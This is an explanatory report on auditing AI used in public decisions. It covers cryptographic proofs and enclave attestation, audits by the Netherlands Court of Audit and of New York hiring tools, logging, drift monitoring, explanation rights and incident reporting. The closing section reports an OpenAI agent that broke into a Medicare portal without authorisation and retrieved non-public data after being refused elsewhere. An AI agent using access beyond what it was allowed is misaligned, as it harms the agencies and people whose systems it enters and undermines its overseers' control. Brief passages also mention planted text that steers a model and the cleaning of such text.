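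Scaramuzza and colleagues also warn of a "deployment integrity" gap. An office could prove results from the approved model during an audit but run a different model in daily use, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Attaching a proof to every letter narrows this gap, because the flag in the letter then has to match the approved model's result, whichever software the office ran.

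### Attestation by secure hardware

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers zero-knowledge proofs still too computationally demanding to be practical for large language models. The alternative is a secure enclave, a shielded part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and model inside it. The hardware uses a key built in by its maker to sign this fingerprint together with a new random number from the person checking. That person verifies the maker's signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old signed fingerprint.

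Schnabl and colleagues used this method in their prototype of attestable audits. The model's provider and the auditor each send encrypted files to the enclave, so neither sees the other's model or test questions. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed result with the model's fingerprint, which users can later compare with that of the model they are using. The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, that the team had compressed to fit into the enclave's limited memory:

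| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Running such a model on 10,000 claims of 500 tokens (word fragments) each would cost the office about $290 in the enclave, compared with $6 on the graphics processor. That is affordable, but the work would take one machine 31 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

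Compression weakens the audit if the provider then deploys the full model. The enclave can attest that the small version came from the large one, but it cannot attest that the two behave alike, and the accuracy figures suggest they do not. The auditor should test the version the office will use.

### A design for grant applications

Bicakci applies attestation to public decisions, with a design for agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to hide its scoring criteria so that applicants cannot write for the machine, while applicants want to know that everyone faced the same criteria. When it adopts its policy, the agency publishes a signed list of fingerprints for the approved model, criteria and instructions. Each application then goes through these steps:

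1. The system records a fingerprint of the original file.
2. It removes hidden text and other invisible content, notes anything that looks like an instruction to the model, and records a fingerprint of the cleaned text.
3. The enclave confirms that it has received this text and runs the model.
4. Before the result leaves the enclave, the hardware signs a bundle containing the fingerprints, the time and the model's assessment.
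5. The bundle goes into a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a human panel makes the decision.

If an applicant appeals, an independent board can check that the agency assessed the file it received, used the approved criteria and did not change the assessment. A benefits office that uses a language model to read uploaded documents could keep the same records. The text is cleaned outside the enclave, so the board would have to repeat the cleaning to check that the agency had not removed a relevant paragraph.

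The design has no prototype and no measured costs. It also does not require the hardware to number its runs. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an official could assess a favoured applicant five times and log only the best result, and every bundle in the log would still be genuine. A counter inside the enclave, or a rule that each application gets exactly one logged run, would make this much harder.

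### Valid proofs of wrong decisions

A proof that an office followed its rule does not show that the rule is good. Even if South Africa's social security agency had proved that it applied its limit on bank deposits correctly to every applicant, the High Court would still have found the check unreasonable.

The data can also be wrong. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that secure computing can establish that a program fetched data from a particular source, but not that the data are true. A model that relies on a year-old payroll record can wrongly flag a claimant even when the proof is valid. To produce the proof, however, the office must state which record it used. A claimant who learns that the model relied on last year's employer knows what to correct, and most people wrongly flagged by automated systems never get information that specific.

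Many legal standards cannot be put in this form. An office could prove that a reviewer kept a file open for 36 minutes, but that would not prove the reviewer considered it. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) calls the difference between what cryptography can prove and what people want to know a "semantic gap". It proposes placing a language model inside an enclave, where the model reads confidential files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits of the files.

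A claimants' group could use such a system to ask whether the office's internal manual lets people submit new evidence on appeal. The signature on the answer would prove that a particular model had processed particular files and output "true", but not that it had interpreted them correctly. The office could also have planted text in the files to influence the answer, though the log would preserve that text for a later dispute. For a question this important, a court could instead order the office to produce the manual.

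### Trusting the maker of the hardware

Attestation replaces trust in the office with trust in the company that made the hardware. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, that company was Amazon, which also ran the servers. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves or interfere with them. When someone discovers a flaw, users can stop accepting signatures from the affected version, but its earlier attestations become doubtful.

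Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. If the checker requires the results to match, an attacker would have to defeat every maker's hardware to forge the result. But the model is more likely to leak, because breaking any one enclave is enough to expose it. A benefits office might accept that tradeoff for a simple risk model, but a company whose language model was expensive to train probably would not.

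Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on a hardware maker, but the systems that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested need secret numbers during set-up. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the set-up has to take place in public view. A large quantum computer could also break these systems. Proof systems based on hash functions avoid both problems, but their proofs are longer and slower to check. They would suit an office that has to defend its decisions many years later.

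Either way, someone has to decide which fingerprint is approved. If the office keeps the list of approved fingerprints itself, it can approve a new model just before using it, and every proof from then on will be valid. Bicakci recognises this conflict of interest and prefers that an independent body, such as a regulator, keep the list. That body would also need the power to examine a model before adding it, because no one can tell from a fingerprint how many correct claims the model will flag.

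## Independent audits and monitoring in use

An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria by people who do not run it. Before an independent body approves a model, an audit has to examine how many correct claims the model flags and how the office uses it. The audit covers a limited period, and the model can start to fail soon afterward, so the office also has to monitor the system in use.

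### How an outside audit runs

The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against criteria. Auditors examining the benefits office's decisions for March, for example, would first settle the criteria, such as "the office flagged every claim that scored 0.7 or more, and no others".

The auditors then collect evidence, including the log of 10,000 scores, the approved model, the letters to claimants and the list of employees who can change the threshold. They also rerun a sample of claims through the model, because they cannot tell from the log alone whether its entries are true. Their access determines which questions they can settle.

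A useful finding states the criterion, the evidence, the cause and the effect. The auditors might find that 40 of the 1,000 flagged claims scored below 0.7 because a manager lowered the threshold for two days without recording it, and that the office therefore held 40 payments without authority. They show the office a draft report so that it can correct factual mistakes, and they publish its reply with the final version. Some months later they return to test the fixes the office promised, for example by trying to change the threshold without recording it.

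The auditors could do all of this well and never notice that 700 flags were wrong, if none of their criteria concerned wrong flags.

### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, wrote its own framework for auditing algorithms because the government had no list of basic requirements for them. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced the framework, which covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT general controls, and ethics. IT general controls are ordinary safeguards, such as rules on who can log in and who can change the software. The Court tried the framework on three algorithms before using it more widely.

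A year later it examined nine algorithms in current use. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Its press release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), names the bodies that passed:

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
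|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks the regularity of benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT general controls |
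| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT general controls |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on pandemic support for businesses | Weak IT general controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Could not verify the algorithm itself |
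| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. In the benefits office, someone with such access could change a claimant's record, and a statistical test of the model would not detect the change. Many of the failures, like this one, had little to do with how sophisticated or opaque the algorithm was. The driver testing office, by contrast, passed the audit with a system that makes a medical decision.

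The Court chose algorithms with large effects and high risks, so its results do not show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. Even if it had chosen the nine at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Passing meant only that the organisation met basic requirements, and the published results contain no error rates.

The Court can publish findings and make recommendations, but it relies on ministers and parliament to make agencies act. The state secretary for digitisation promised to tackle the shortcomings. The Court called the replies of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with that promise. It also warned against assuming that switching off an algorithm is the safe choice. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets,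 which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

In 2024 the Court examined all of central government. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of around half of them. In February 2026, DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported faults in the tools the probation service used to judge whether offenders were likely to reoffend. The service was not among the nine organisations audited in 2022. Government Technology reports that New York State's comptroller also found that safeguards had not kept pace with state agencies' use of AI, which includes monitoring prisoners' phone calls.

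### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor can work for a separate company and still depend heavily on the organisation under audit. How heavily depends on who pays, who sets the criteria, who grants access and who publishes the result:

| Audit | Who pays | Who sets the criteria | Who grants access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit | The state | The Court, after consulting agencies | The law | The Court |
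| New York City hiring audit | The employer or the tool's vendor | The city, but without a pass mark | The employer or vendor | The employer, in summary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The certified organisation | The standard, within a scope the organisation chooses | The organisation | The organisation decides what to show beyond the certificate |

Publishing audit reports may matter more than who pays for them, though payment gets the most attention because an auditor who gives clients failing results may lose them. Outsiders who can read the full report can catch a lenient auditor, whoever paid, and even a strict auditor achieves little if the client can withhold a bad report. Access also matters, because an auditor without a right to the data sees only what the client offers.

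### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

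New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to cases in which the employer relies exclusively on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test, so a missing audit does not prove a breach. *Null Compliance* (2024), which found just 13 distinct audit reports, takes its title from this situation.

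For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for more audits. By November 2024 they had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Yet more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

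The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

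A ratio can also look better than it is, because auditors leave out applicants whose sex or race they do not know. Suppose 50 more people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and the ratio 0.53. If they were all women and the tool advanced them, the rate would be 90/150 and the ratio 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The 70% figure is a worst case, since missing applicants rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

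Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow test data if an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios come out near 1 however the tool scores real applicants. Most reports used past applications, but the rules let auditors pool several employers' data, so a published audit might include few or none of the employer's own applicants, and readers often could not tell.

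The city's enforcement was weak too. According to DLA Piper, the state comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published.

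The city required auditors to be independent but let employers mostly decide what auditors could access and what was published, which made the audits worse. The law still did some good because it required employers to publish something, which let outsiders discover how poor the audits were. Outsiders cannot do this for most systems that public bodies use.

### What a certificate covers

A supplier may show the benefits office a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires an organisation to have a management system for AI, including a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a procedure for correcting faults. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, and it can exclude controls listed in the standard if it gives written reasons.

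The certificate is evidence that the supplier had such procedures and followed them when the certifier looked. It does not show that any particular model is accurate, fair or lawful. Management has to approve the remaining risks, but there is no maximum error rate, as in the European draft on risk management. The benefits office could therefore formally accept 700 wrong flags a month and still qualify. A buyer should at least read the certificate's scope, because it might cover the supplier's chatbot but not the model that scores claims.

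ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, such as those on auditors' competence, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An accreditation body can use it to judge whether a certifier is fit for the work. This gives a buyer more reason to trust that the certifier did the audit properly, but the audit still covers only the management system.

Audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models leave a similar gap. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, but those audits will not cover the threshold a benefits office chose, the payroll records it fed into the model or the time it gives its reviewers.

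### What a log must hold

To reconstruct one claimant's decision a year later, an auditor needs more than the score. The benefits office should keep:

- the claim data exactly as the model received them, with the source and date of each record
- the version of the model, the threshold and every other setting, including any instructions to a language model
- the model's raw output, before other software turned it into a score or a label
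- what the reviewer saw, when they opened the file, what they decided and why
- the letter, the payment or hold, and the result of any appeal

Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions shows what happens when parts of the record are missing. Yorke ran 17 set-ups of GPT-4o, then lost the raw outputs when the cloud environment that stored them was deleted. Labels and scores survived for only eight set-ups. The later repeat runs used a general model name, which the supplier can redirect to a newer version, so nobody can tell whether the model had changed in between. A researcher can report these gaps as limitations in a paper, but an office with the same gaps could not explain to a court why it had withheld someone's money.

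The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, to help people identify risks and monitor the system. Except for remote biometric identification, the Act does not list what each record must contain. A provider could log the time of each score and the software version without storing the claim data behind the score. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

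Six months is a short time to keep logs of benefits decisions, because an appeal can easily take longer. But keeping them longer increases the risk to privacy, since they contain details of people's rents, wages and sometimes illnesses. A sensible compromise is to keep the full record until the time for appeals has run out, then delete the personal data and keep the settings and totals.

### Noticing drift

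Drift is a change in the incoming cases, or in what they mean, that makes a model less reliable than it was in testing. Suppose payroll records start to reach the benefits office a month late. The model now flags some people just because they changed jobs and misses some real errors. It still flags about 1,000 claims, but only 200 of them contain an error, down from 300.

The simplest check is to count flags each month. If each of 10,000 claims has a 10% chance of a flag, the expected count is 1,000 and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so nearly every normal month will fall between 910 and 1,090. This check would catch a threshold changed by mistake but miss the late payroll records, because they hardly change the total.

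To catch those, the office needs to know how many flags are right. Each month, someone outside the review team could thoroughly check a random 200 of the flagged claims. At the normal precision of 30%, about 60 will contain an error, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. At 20%, the expected number is 40. The office must decide how low the number may fall before it raises an alarm:

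| Alarm if the sample contains | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of catching the fall in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 47 errors or fewer | About one month in 40 | 90% |
| 40 errors or fewer | About one month in 1,000 | 54% |

The first limit is better here because a false alarm every three years or so takes some staff time, while each month of undetected drift adds 100 wrong flags and 100 missed errors. At 36 minutes each, the checks take 120 hours a month, a fifth of the reviewers' time. An office that cannot spare this time could check fewer claims, but it would notice drift later.

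If reviewers uphold most wrong flags, precision measured from their own decisions will stay high while the real precision falls. Most offices will be tempted to measure it this way because it requires no extra work.

### When to suspend a system

An alarm does not always mean that the office should switch the model off. Even at 20% precision, reviewing flagged claims finds four times as many errors as reviewing the same number of randomly chosen claims. The office would do better to repair the payroll feed and, until then, keep reviewing flagged claims without holding the payments. This would limit the harm to claimants immediately, but the office would pay some faulty claims it would otherwise have stopped.

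This kind of comparison doesn't apply to other faults. If the rule turns out to be unlawful, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the office has to stop applying it however accurate the model is. The office should also stop using the system if the log fails, because it can no longer explain its decisions. Managers should write down these conditions before launch and name the person who can act on them, because by the time a problem appears, a manager may have savings targets that depend on the system.

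The AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. The Act sets no numerical threshold for such a risk, so an office that has set its own alarm limits in advance will find the duty much easier to apply.

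### What appeals reveal

Claimants know things that the office does not, such as the date they left a job. A successful appeal can therefore expose a fault that nobody thought to test for. If five claimants win appeals in one month because the office used old payroll records, the office should correct all five decisions and then search the log for everyone else whose records came from the same source, including people who never appealed.

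But the number of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the number of errors. Suppose the reviewers leave 420 wrong flags in place, a tenth of those claimants appeal and half of those appeals succeed. The office would count 21 errors, or 5% of the true number. Some people do not appeal because they do not know that the decision was wrong, cannot wait for the result or have nobody to help them. People whom the office overpaid by mistake are also unlikely to complain. Those who do appeal may lose because the rules exclude their evidence, as happened to applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant.

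The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) describes a scenario in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, in which a patient's condition worsens during the weeks it takes to appeal an automated denial. It also points out that civil rights enforcement still depends largely on individual complaints, although unfair treatment by an algorithm may be visible only in statistics on many patients. An office with complete logs can find, for example, that a system refuses people with a particular disability twice as often as others, which a patient cannot tell from a single refusal letter.

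### The right to an explanation

An appeal is easier to write if the claimant knows what to dispute. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled her to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result.

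The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might satisfy that duty. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The benefits office could write, for example, "Your score was 0.74. If our records had shown that you left your job in May, it would have been 0.58, and we would not have held your payment." A claimant can act on this without understanding the model. To write this letter, the office must have logged the data and kept the version of the model it used.

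A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. This weakens the argument that an office cannot explain anything because its supplier keeps information secret.

The ruling concerns automated decisions, so an office could try to avoid it by arguing that a human reviewer decided. Under the AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system also have the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. But only people who ask will get an explanation, and many will not know that a model was involved.

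### Registers and their gaps

A public register lets people look up which AI systems an authority uses and what each one is for. In the Netherlands, though, only 5% of the 433 AI systems, or about 22, were in the national register. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) notes that 70 government organisations had reported the 433 systems and that not every system had to be registered. The low percentage does not prove that organisations broke a rule, but someone looking up a particular system would probably not have found it.

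New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools. In a 2026 follow-up audit, the state comptroller found that the city still lacked a complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report contained a record number of tools. Because that number counts only the tools agencies chose to report, it can rise every year while an unknown number remain unreported. Auditors could estimate how many are missing by comparing the inventory with the city's software purchases.

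Under the AI Act, public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. The entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public. People subject to these systems may be detained or deported because of a mistake, and they will have the least information about which systems exist. Even a complete entry can mislead if nobody updates it, as happened with Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check.

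### Reporting incidents late

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination caused by a benefits model could qualify. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a probable link between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Shorter deadlines apply to deaths and to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers an incident must inform the provider immediately.

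An Australian case shows why the starting point of such a deadline matters. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament:

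| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
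| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also reports that the agent did not access individuals' medical records, so the direct harm was apparently small. But for 83 days the agency did not know that its server would carry out a stranger's instructions without a password, and anyone else could have used the same weakness. Late notice also makes a company's account harder to check. An agency that deleted its server logs after 60 days, for example, would have had no logs from June to compare with OpenAI's account.

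OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better. If a 15-day limit like the AI Act's had applied from 12 August, the company would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. The limit would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of agent runs.

The government lost time too. OpenAI had sent its warning to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, and the warning took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers companies' reporting obligations and how agencies pass on warnings. Services Australia, which holds information on about 27.5 million people according to the Australian National Audit Office,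 had been slow to report its own data breaches. It notified the privacy regulator of 165 breaches over seven years, and reported 117 of those at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

Stricter deadlines would help with delays of this kind, where an organisation already knows what happened. Finding a breach in June rather than August would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents while they were running, or Services Australia to notice a server executing commands that none of its staff had sent.
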